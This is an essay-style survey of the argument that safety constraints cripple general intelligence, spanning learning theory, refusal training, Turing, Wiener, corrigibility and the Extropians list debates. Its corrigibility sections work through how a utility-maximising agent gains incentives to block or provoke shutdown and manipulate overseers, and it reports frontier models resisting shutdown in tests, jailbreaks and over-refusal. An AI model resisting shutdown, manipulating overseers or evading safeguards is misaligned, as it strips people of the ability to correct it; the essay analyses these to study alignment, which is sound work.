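# The argument that safety constraints cripple general intelligence: its history and its tests

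## The argument and the terms it depends on

The argument that safety constraints cripple general intelligence is a family of claims about artificial intelligence, nearly as old as the field. Its supporters hold that a machine kept to safety rules cannot be fully intelligent, so anyone who wants full intelligence must give up some safety. In this dispute, a safety constraint is any restriction adopted to prevent harm, whether on an AI system's goals, answers, knowledge or autonomy, or on its developers. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very different fields, including unfamiliar ones. An artificial system that has it is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and others have since made their own versions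 of the argument.

Reduced to its general form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety constraints remove options from a learning system.
2. General intelligence needs those options.
3. Therefore safety constraints lower general intelligence.

The first premise is close to true by definition when the constraint is a ban, but it fits less well when developers teach a system what people want, since that adds information. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In its weak form, it says that an intelligent system needs many options, which hardly anyone doubts. The argument depends on the strong form, that the system needs the particular options that safety rules take away. The word "cripple" also implies a large loss. A system that lost one per cent of its ability would satisfy the conclusion as stated above, but nobody would describe it as crippled.

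### What the constraint falls on

The argument changes with the thing under restriction, and so does the evidence that could settle it.

| What people constrain | The resulting claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | A machine that must accept orders and correction cannot use its own judgement | Performance of systems that people can overrule or switch off |
| Goals | A mind with fixed aims cannot keep learning | Whether fixed-goal systems adapt to unfamiliar settings |
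| Thoughts | Forbidden lines of thought block discovery | Inventiveness with and without limits on the search |
| Answers | Training a model to decline requests makes it worse at other work | Test scores before and after safety training |
| Knowledge | Leaving out dangerous facts damages neighbouring knowledge | Models trained with and without the material |
| Developers | Rules on laboratories delay or prevent AGI | The pace of research under stricter and looser rules |

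A result in one row rarely applies to another. For example, if a chatbot scores as well after refusal training as before, that doesn't show whether a machine with fixed goals could become generally intelligent.

Restrictions can also limit something other than intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI scientists from several countries, treats AGI as the combination of three separate properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, the last meaning competence at a task. A robotic lawn mower has considerable autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would combine autonomy with high intelligence in one narrow field. A rule that a person must approve each action therefore limits autonomy and may not reduce competence. The same document also recommends limiting intelligence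 in some safety-critical systems, on the ground that most tasks do not need the most capable system available. Whether those limits would make the systems less useful is an open question.

### Two directions of incompatibility

People who say that safety and general intelligence are incompatible may mean that safety constraints make a system less intelligent. Or they may mean that constraints fail once a system is intelligent enough, because it will get around any rule or become too complex for anyone to check.

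*The Alignment Trap* (2025) is an example of the second claim. It presents a series of impossibility proofs and concludes that growth in capability makes safety guarantees both essential and impossible. One remedy it lists is to limit capability to a level at which people can still verify the system. The proofs concern guarantees and don't imply that safe systems are unintelligent. A system might behave well for years without anyone being able to prove that it always will.

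The two claims also lead to different predictions. If constraints lower intelligence, constrained systems should do worse on tests of ability. If intelligence defeats constraints, constrained systems should do well on those tests, and the constraints should fail more often as ability rises. For a single constraint on a single system, the claims even conflict, because a constraint that the system has escaped no longer limits its intelligence. Evidence of an AI system evading its safeguards is therefore poor support for the view that safeguards lower intelligence, though debaters often use it that way.

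A third possibility is that poor safety limits capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on possible paths beyond human-level AI, suggests that difficulties with alignment (getting a system to act as people intend) may hold back capability, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research. The report does not estimate how large this effect would be.

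*Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) makes a related argument about models' behaviour. It contends that training against misuse leaves models "paranoid and insane" about anything close to a forbidden subject, and for that reason favours removing most safeguards against hacking. The post contains no measurements, but it proposes a usable test, which is to give a model a graded series of prompts, from nearly about hacking to plainly unrelated, and see whether it treats the user worse as the prompts get closer to hacking. A positive result would show that guardrails damage behaviour, but not whether they damage intelligence.

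### What a ban costs

The part of the argument that sounds most like mathematics is the step from fewer options to worse results. Let *A* be the set of all plans open to a system, *S* the subset that the rules permit, and *V*(*a*) the value of plan *a*. Then

max *V* over *S* ≤ max *V* over *A*.

The argument is correct insofar as a constraint can never raise the best available score. The best permitted plan is itself a member of *A*, so the best plan in *A* scores at least as high.

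The loss can be zero under this inequality, however. Suppose four plans are worth 6, 7, 9 and 10. Banning the first causes no loss, because the plan worth 10 is still available. Banning the last causes a loss of 1. Banning the first three removes three quarters of the options and still causes no loss. The number of options removed is therefore a poor guide to the loss, which depends on whether the best plan is banned and, if it is, on how good the best remaining plan is.

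This calculation assumes a system that examines every plan and picks the best. Real systems have limited time, so a restriction can help or hurt them, depending on what it excludes. Suppose the system can look at only two of the four plans, drawn at random, and takes the better one. Over the six possible pairs, the plan it takes is worth 9.17 on average. Banning the plan worth 6 raises the average to 9.67, because the system no longer spends a draw on a bad option. Banning the plan worth 10 lowers the average to 8.33.

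### Why learning needs restrictions

Learning is this kind of limited search. In 1986, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli described generalisation as a search through a vast space of possible definitions, in which the central problem is how to use data, assumptions and prior knowledge to narrow the search. Mitchell had made the underlying argument in a short 1980 paper on the need for biases in learning. By bias he meant any reason, apart from agreement with the examples seen so far, for preferring one explanation over another. This is now usually called inductive bias.

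A small example shows why a learner needs some restriction on the rules it considers. Three objects each either belong to a category or do not, which allows eight possible rules. A learner sees that the first object belongs and the second does not. Two rules still fit, and they differ only on the third object. If the learner considers every possible rule and judges them only by whether they fit the evidence, it has no reason to choose between these two. More examples do not help, because the rules that still fit always split evenly on any object not yet seen, so the learner can memorise examples but cannot generalise from them.

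David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s extend the point from one learner to all of them. Averaged over every possible yes-or-no problem, every learning method is right exactly half the time on cases it has not seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates how odd this is with cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. A scientist who kept the worst one would do equally well on average over all possible problems.

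A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems that actually arise. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore do not show that all methods are equal in practice, and Wolpert warns against reading them as a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. For the dispute over safety, the theorems mean that "fewer options, therefore less intelligence" fails as a general law of learning, because an unrestricted learner has no automatic advantage over a restricted one.

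A worked example makes the contrast with the four plans visible. Take ten measurements at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10:

1.2, 1.9, 3.1, 4.0, 4.8, 6.1, 7.1, 7.8, 9.1, 9.9

The data points come from the line *y* = *x*, with errors of at most 0.2. One learner may use only straight lines, while the other may use any polynomial of degree nine or less, which has up to ten adjustable numbers. Every straight line is also such a polynomial, with the higher terms set to zero, so the first learner chooses from a subset of the second learner's options.

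On the ten known points the inequality holds, as it must. The polynomial passes through all of them exactly, while the best straight line misses most of them slightly. At the eleventh point, whose true value is 11, the straight line predicts 10.93 and the polynomial predicts 22.0. The polynomial fits every small error as if it were part of the pattern, and the calculation for *x* = 11 multiplies some of those errors by more than 200. Its predictions are worst outside the range of the data, and midway between the fifth and sixth points it is off by less than 0.1. But general intelligence, by definition, includes solving unfamiliar problems, and there the restricted learner does far better.

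The learner restricted to straight lines does better because the restriction suits the process that produced the points. If that process had been strongly curved, no straight line could have described it. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) identified this as a basic difficulty for the learning programs of their day. If the language a program uses to express concepts is unsuitable, the program may be unable to describe a new concept and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically. The strongest support that learning theory offers the argument against safety constraints is that a badly chosen restriction can make some knowledge impossible to learn.

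The usefulness of inductive bias is not a defence of safety rules either. A preference for straight lines helps learning because many things in the world are roughly straight. People adopt a rule against explaining how to make poisons because poisons kill, and the rule need not match the structure of chemistry. Some safety constraints may help learning, others may hinder it, and many may have no effect. The mathematics does not settle which of these is true of a given constraint, so the answer has to come from tests on actual systems.

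### How a language model learns to refuse

Most of the available tests concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build them. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an immense quantity of text. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model a broad base of knowledge.

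Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the pretrained model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answer they rate highly. Developers teach refusal in a similar way. According to reporting by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel, summarised in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »* (Guillaud, 2026), companies put models through exercises that reward them for declining questions judged dangerous, and the models will then probably also refuse questions statistically close to the forbidden ones. That closeness also explains over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

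Developers use fine-tuning to make models safer, but also to make them better at mathematics and programming, by rewarding answers that a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training. A comparison between a pretrained model and the finished product therefore measures the effects of safety training together with those of every other change made in between. Developers may also add safeguards at other stages, by removing dangerous material before pretraining or by placing a filter around the finished model that blocks certain questions and answers without changing its weights.

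Capability is what a system can do when it tries, as distinct from what it is willing to do, so a model that refuses a task may still be fully able to do it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", a word they put in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models have intentions. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that skill even if he fails in poor light. Similarly, a model that normally refuses may answer when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training, though its ability has not changed.

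A model's success can also mislead us about its abilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic. So they insist on reliable success across many questions, for the right reason.

Harding and Sharadin's account also separates safeguards that debaters tend to lump together. They identify a model with its weights and design, and treat filters as part of the conditions under which people use it. On that view, a filter cannot reduce the model's capability, although it may make the product less useful. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could destroy abilities as well as make the model refuse to use them. Researchers call such a loss of ability an alignment tax. To find one, they have to test the model on tasks it has no reason to refuse,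 or find a way past the refusals.

Many published safety scores measure a model's refusals rather than its abilities. In December 2026, *Toward a safer future* introduced an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, and rates how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model that refused half of all harmless questions would score badly on such an index even if it were able to answer all of them.

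## Infallible and obedient machines: Turing, Wiener and corrigibility

The oldest versions of the argument were made before any machine was capable enough to test them on. They concern the long-standing demands that machines never make mistakes and that they follow orders.

### Turing on mistakes

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then under development at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Near the end, he took up an objection from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing had shown in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is provable. A machine built to do this must therefore sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection,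 a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision about any formula.

Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, whose builders could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people readily give them another chance. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems establish almost exactly that, but they have no bearing on how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that, on this reasoning, mathematicians and computers both judge statements by computable processes, so both will sometimes err, and once mistakes are possible Gödel's theorem no longer separates them. The logician Martin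 Davis endorses this argument, while the physicist Roger Penrose holds that human error is irrelevant.

A year later, in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing illustrated the value of fallible methods with a story about the mathematician Gauss as a schoolboy. Asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, Gauss wrote down 483 at once, because he had noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps and used a shortcut. Turing then imagined a later exercise in which one number breaks the pattern, with 112 where the steps require 111. Gauss might not notice, and his total would then be 1 too low. Slower children, adding the numbers one by one, would probably get it right.

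A rule against all mistakes would have prohibited the shortcut. So Turing did identify a restriction that reduces intelligence, and this effect has a mathematical basis. But hardly any safety rule is as extreme as this restriction, which allows no false answer to any question, however contrived.

In the 1948 report, Turing also wrote that an untrained infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. Turing used "discipline" to mean what turns a brain or machine into a universal machine, which carries out any instructions given to it in a suitable language. A person with discipline alone would have no common sense, would obey ridiculous orders without flinching, and would sink into a kind of coma after finishing them. Turing used "initiative" for whatever else intelligence requires.

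Supporters of the argument against constraints can quote Turing's view that obedience is not enough. But in the same report he treated discipline as a necessary part of intelligence, because proper communication is impossible without it. He proposed two ways to combine discipline with initiative. Engineers could start with a fully disciplined machine and let it make more and more choices for itself, or train an unorganised machine in both at once. He recommended trying both methods, and did not suggest that increasing either discipline or initiative had to reduce the other.

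### A modern proof about accuracy and trust

In September 2025 the computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) published a result in the same tradition under the title *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. It looks like a proof of the whole argument against safety constraints. Its meaning depends on three definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
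- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it always matches or exceeds human capability, so a single problem that a person can solve and the system cannot is enough to disqualify it.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. Its proof adapts Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Let *A* be a safe system that answers such questions. We can then write a short program, *Q*, that runs *A* on its own text to check whether *Q* halts. If *A* answers "does not halt", *Q* stops immediately. If *A* gives any other answer, *Q* loops forever.

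If *A* answers "does not halt", *Q* halts, and *A* has made a false claim. If *A* answers "halts", *Q* loops for ever, and the claim is again false. A safe system can therefore only answer "don't know", in which case *Q* never halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow these steps and conclude that *Q* runs for ever. That person has solved a problem *A* cannot solve, so *A* is not an AGI under the definition.

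Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to planning and to finding routes through a network. They also show that patching the system doesn't help. Developers could add the right answer for *Q*, but that would create a new system, and someone could write a new *Q* for it.

The proof is sound, but the person's advantage in it comes from standing outside the system. If *A* drew the same conclusion and announced it, *Q* would halt and the conclusion would be wrong. People are open to similar traps. Nobody can truthfully answer "Will you answer no to this question?" with a yes or a no, though an onlooker may be able to predict the outcome. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, and they note that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

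Turing avoided the difficulty by permitting mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a looser standard than perfect accuracy, under which a system may give its answers with some probability, as long as that probability is within 0.25 of the true one for every program. Even then, the system must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability of at least 0.99. The looser standard is still a guarantee about every possible input. The theorem does not apply to a system that is merely right most of the time, as Turing had in mind, because such a system gives no such guarantee.

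Ordinary safety training has little to do with this meaning of "safe". A chatbot trained to decline certain harmful requests still makes false statements about other things, so it is unsafe under the definition and the theorem places no limit on it. Conversely, a system that gave anyone correct instructions for making a nerve agent could count as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan later retitled their paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new title describes the theorem better and no longer suggests that refusal training makes a model stupid.

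*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies related mathematics to systems that rewrite themselves. It concludes that an algorithm can certify that a general system is safe at one fixed moment, but that no algorithm can keep that certificate valid through every change the system makes to itself. Only narrow systems can be certified permanently. Like *The Alignment Trap*, the paper describes an obstacle to proving safety, and giving up permanent certificates does not by itself make a system more intelligent.

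### Wiener's slave and Samuel's reply

Turing's 1947 lecture also touched on obedience. He said that the people building computers at first intended to treat them as slaves, giving them only jobs that their users had thought out in detail. He asked whether that had to continue, and imagined a machine that altered its own instructions until it resembled a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more. He would have called that machine intelligent, but he did not discuss in the lecture whether it would still take orders.

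Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, did ask. The article appeared in the journal *Science* and contains a short passage on slavery, which can be set out as follows:

1. People want a slave to be intelligent, so that the slave can help with their tasks.
2. They also want the slave to be subservient.
3. Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together.
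4. Machines are becoming more efficient and operate at an ever higher psychological level.
5. Therefore the domination of people by machines, which the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen, is coming nearer.

The argument depends on its third step, which Wiener supports only with an example. He supposes that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. Even if this conjecture about history is true, the philosophers remain clever but do not obey. Wiener offers no case in which obedience made anyone less intelligent, and his conclusion is a warning about control. The physicist David Deutsch has since made the stronger claim, absent from Wiener's article, that a general intelligence must be able to disobey.

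The word "complete" also matters, because two qualities may be incompatible at their extremes but compatible at much lower degrees. A surgeon who follows nearly every hospital rule but breaks one in an emergency is not completely subservient, and following the other rules does not make the surgeon noticeably less intelligent.

Most of Wiener's article is about losing control of machines that do exactly what they are told. He describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because unsold bottles pile up for six months before anyone learns that production should have stopped. He also worried that a machine may act so fast that people do not know when to turn it off until it is too late. He therefore urged people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

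Wiener cited checkers (draughts) programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control, because they learned the game and beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of these programs, replied in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are those of its programmer, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

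Samuel's reply weakens the analogy, because an enslaved person has wishes of their own before anyone gives them an order and a checkers program has none. But Samuel also relied on a view of how people would build intelligent machines. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reports his opinion that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, and that people must therefore understand intelligence before they can program it. Their control would grow with their understanding. Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a self-learning machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He guessed that the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

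Language models are self-learning in the sense that worried Samuel's contemporaries, even though they are not copies of the brain, because developers do not write the rules that training produces. Samuel's assurance that understanding would come first has therefore not held. His remark about subsidiary intentions has held up better, but it now counts against his conclusion, because a machine with no will of its own can still have a subsidiary reason to stay switched on if staying on helps it do what its programmer asked.

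### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this into a technical problem. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as switching it off or changing its goals. Corrigibility means leaving people able to correct the system, not carrying out every order, so it differs from the obedience that Isaac Asimov wrote into the laws of his fictional robots.

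The problem concerns an agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility, utility being a number that measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goal. Soares and colleagues want such an agent to meet five requirements:

- It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It does not prevent people from pressing the button.
- It does not cause them to press it.
- Any new agents or subsystems it creates also shut down.
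- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Even a harmless instruction such as fetching coffee, an example used in Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, can give a robot a reason to resist being shut down. Suppose that a robot receives 10 points for delivering a cup of coffee, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will press its shutdown button on the way. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If it blocks the button, losing 1 point for the delay, it is certain to deliver the coffee and ends with 9 points. A robot that maximises its points will therefore block the button, even if it has no fear of death or wish for freedom.

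The natural remedy is to award the robot points for shutting down after a press. The table shows its expected score for each course of action as that award rises, if it also loses 1 point for causing a press.

| Award for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 14 |

With an award of 0 or 5, the robot scores highest by blocking the button. With an award of 15, it does best by getting someone to press the button, for instance by frightening them. Leaving the button alone is best only when the award is near 10, the value of the coffee itself. In this example, that means between 7.5 and about 11.7. This margin exists only because interfering loses the robot points. If a more capable robot lost only a tenth of a point by interfering, the award would have to be between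 9.75 and about 10.17. The safe range narrows as the robot becomes more capable, which is a small numerical example of Wiener's warning.

Utility indifference means setting the award equal to what the agent would have gained by carrying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with a scene in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A highly intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

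Indifference meets some of the five requirements but gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose that the button's wiring comes loose and the robot would lose half a point by repairing it. With an award of 10, the robot expects 10 points whether the button works or not. Repairing the wiring would lower its score to 9.5, so it leaves the wiring loose. For the same reason, it may build a helper that has no button. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, stated that no proposal yet satisfied every requirement and that the problem was "wide-open".

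Later theorems have made the difficulty more precise. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises three by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting modest-seeming conditions of rationality will often try to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward function cannot meet all five requirements across a broad class of situations. The proof does not rule out designs in which the agent ranks several objectives separately.

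Some researchers have changed the requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, on the ground that an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, goes further and recommends an AI whose final goal is to be shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. This design corresponds to the bottom row of the table and faces the objection of Soares and colleagues that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein considers this danger less serious than they do.

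None of these results shows that a corrigible agent must be less intelligent. The fifth requirement is that the agent otherwise pursues its goal, so any loss of competence counts as a failure of the design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) says its method can make any goal corrigible while meeting that requirement. It also says that a proposal by Thornley can reduce performance. In that proposal, the agent compares only courses of action of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer life. The effect of corrigibility on performance thus seems to vary from one design to another, and there are few measurements of it on capable systems.

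### Whether corrigibility is "anti-natural"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, came to believe that the failures had a deeper cause. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he called corrigibility "anti-natural" to the kind of reasoning that picks actions for their consequences. An agent that can plan well in unfamiliar settings has a general skill of noticing obstacles and getting round them, and shutdown is an obstacle to almost every goal. Developers who want corrigibility are therefore asking for an exception to the skill that makes the agent capable. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general method, then trying to make it answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

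The comparison comes closer than anything in Wiener to the claim that safety and general intelligence conflict. A false sum is hard to keep isolated in a system that understands addition. Either the system corrects it, or the error spreads to other sums. If an agent similarly corrects a shutdown constraint, the constraint fails. If the error spreads instead, the agent's planning gets worse. Yudkowsky mainly feared that the constraint would fail, and concluded that people should not build such agents until they know how to control them. Those who want to drop the constraints agree with part of his diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion.

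But the arithmetic comparison assumes that the agent's goal is already fixed on something other than what people want, so correction always looks like interference. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had rejected that assumption in the essay *Corrigibility* (2017). Christiano imagined an agent that tries to do what its user would want it to do at each moment. Most users want to stay informed and in control, so an agent that served them would help them stay that way. Christiano also expected that the agent would not need to be perfectly corrigible at first, because a roughly corrigible agent would help its user find and repair its remaining faults and would become more corrigible over time.

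To adapt the coffee example to this view, suppose that the robot aims to give its user what they want but is unsure what that is. There is a 60 per cent chance that the coffee would be worth 10 to the user, and a 40 per cent chance that it would make the user ill, which is worth −20. The user knows which is the case and will press the button only if the coffee is harmful. Blocking the button gives the robot an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 1 = −3, while leaving it alone gives 6. Allowing correction improves the robot's expected score because the user's decision to press the button carries information that the robot lacks.

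The example also shows where Christiano's reply is weakest. The incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of what the user wants or is wrong about whose wishes count. It also depends on the agent already trying to serve a person's interests, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls building such an agent a difficult open problem.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gave a different answer in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024). Harms accepts that corrigibility conflicts with an agent's other goals when developers add it as a side condition, and proposes making it the agent's only goal. The agent would fetch coffee because its user had asked, and would regard itself as a possibly flawed tool that the user may need to repair. Means-end reasoning then favours correction. The robot with the loose wire would mend the wire because a working button is part of its goal, and it would have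 no use for a helper without a working button.

Harms's proposal removes the exception from Yudkowsky's arithmetic if developers can specify corrigibility and train an agent to have it as its only goal. Whether they can is an open question. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Harms disagree mostly about how hard it is to give an agent the right goal. If Christiano or Harms is right about what such a goal would do, an agent that had it could plan as well as any other and still accept correction.

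*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a journal paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which reports that unfinished tasks led some frontier language models to resist shutdown in tests. This supports Wiener's warning, but it does not show that the models that accepted shutdown were less capable.

### Tools and agents

If nobody can guarantee that an agent will accept correction, one alternative is to build a tool instead. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than people do but only displays the result. A tool of this kind works out which action would best serve a purpose and explains its answer, while an agent also carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI could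 remain a tool, and that MIRI had neglected this possibility.

A tool in this sense has less autonomy than an agent but need not be less intelligent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disputed this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), with one argument from economics and another from learning. The economic argument is that a person who must approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that let their systems act will beat those that do not. Wiener had noticed the same difference in speed, but saw it as a danger rather than a competitive disadvantage for tools.

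Branwen's argument from learning matters more here because it concerns intelligence itself. A system that can choose its own actions can also choose which data to look at, which experiments to try and how long to think about a problem. It learns more from the same effort than a system that receives whatever people give it. On this account, a ban on action makes a system less useful and also takes away some of its means of becoming intelligent.

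By 2026 Branwen's economic prediction seemed correct, because developers could have sold only advisers but had built agents as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that people have increasingly used them in crimes such as automated cyberattacks.

The trend is weaker evidence for the argument from learning. Autonomy and intelligence rose together, but developers also put more computing power and money into training, so the trend does not show which caused which. A fair test would compare two similar models, one trained with the freedom to act and one trained without it. Developers can also let a model learn by acting in a closed test environment, where it runs programs and sees the results, and then release it with permission only to give advice. The released model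 has the same weights it would have had as an agent, so it keeps whatever it learned by acting. Its users, however, have to spend time approving and carrying out its suggestions.

*The Law of Stop* favours outer restrictions like these for agents too. It argues that because no one can ensure from the inside that an agent will stop, regulators should require gates and permissions that limit what it can do before anyone needs to stop it. Such limits can slow an agent or prevent it from finishing a job. But they leave its goals and training unchanged, so they do not require the exception in its reasoning that Yudkowsky thought a capable planner would not tolerate.

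## Rules imposed on a mind: the mailing-list dispute of 1998 to 2002

The Extropians list was an email group for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. The philosopher Max More had co-founded the organisation behind it, the Extropy Institute, which More and Vita-More describe as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. Between 1998 and 2002 the list's members argued repeatedly over whether fixed rules would protect people from an intelligent machine or wreck the machine.

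Most of them were thinking of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. As the list member Hara Ra (1998) recalled them, a robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Hara Ra added that Asimov had invented the laws to create conflicts for his plots.

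### The Prime Directive

On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long, half-finished design for an AI that would improve its own program. In a section headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", he gave the directive as "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." He called what this prohibited "coercion", which in these debates meant imposing on an AI a rule that did not follow from its other goals or beliefs.

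The Australian writer Damien Broderick (1998) thought the directive silly. In *AI Prime Directive*, he told Yudkowsky to calm down, since nobody had ever taken the Three Laws seriously, least of all Asimov. Yudkowsky replied by quoting Asimov's recollection that AI researchers sometimes told him the laws would be a good guide. Yudkowsky expected investors and managers to want such laws too. He called coercions "fundamentally irrational" and said that an AI under absolute orders would go insane. He argued that builders who make an AI irrational in one place will find it irrational in others they do not expect. He was still making a similar argument in 2022, when he compared corrigibility to a false sum in a mind that understands addition.

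Broderick's deeper objection was that nobody can know in advance which goals another intelligence will regard as arbitrary, or even which goals they would regard as arbitrary themselves in other circumstances. Someone who believes the world is flat has a logical reason not to walk towards the horizon, but loses that reason on learning that the world is round. Yudkowsky conceded on 12 September that the directive might be unachievable, but denied that builders could therefore add any coercion they liked. He redrafted it to forbid coercions and lies, and to require programmers to check the AI's reasoning about goals three times and make sure the AI knew it was fallible. Otherwise, they were to let the AI make up its own mind.

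The new wording still required someone to recognise a coercion. Two days later Michael Lorrey, another member, suggested a single rule, that the AI should work out what best served its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky answered with a test. A rule was a coercion if the AI could not think of it by itself, using only pure logic, however good the rule might be for humans. He wrote that there should be "no basic rules at all", not even a rule to serve the truth.

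The test excludes too much. A system can use logic to work out what follows from a goal, but it cannot get its first goal that way, just as facts about a room's temperature cannot settle whether the room ought to be warmer. By this standard, kindness is as much a coercion as selfishness. Lorrey similarly argued that an AI must have at least one primary goal, and Yudkowsky replied that the programmer did not have to force it on the AI.

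Yudkowsky's substitute was an "interim goal system", which he described in March 1999. The AI assumes that one of its options is the most correct and reasons from there. But that assumption gives it no reason to think that the correct option includes human survival. In November 1999 Ross Finlayson warned that an AI that wanted more computers might conclude, truthfully and logically, that it would be better off without people, because their cars use so much useful steel. He therefore wanted programmers to reinforce the preservation of humanity as well as keep errors out of the AI's reasoning.

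### How a rule might do damage

Yudkowsky's posts of 1998 don't explain how a rule would drive a machine insane. He came closer the next February in *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999), with a thought experiment about two AIs that differ only in their goals. He attributed one to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gave it a fixed goal, to maximise joy, but no reason for that goal. His own AI had reasons for its goals and could examine them. Both had precautions, such as not harming people, and at first both would make nearly the same choices.

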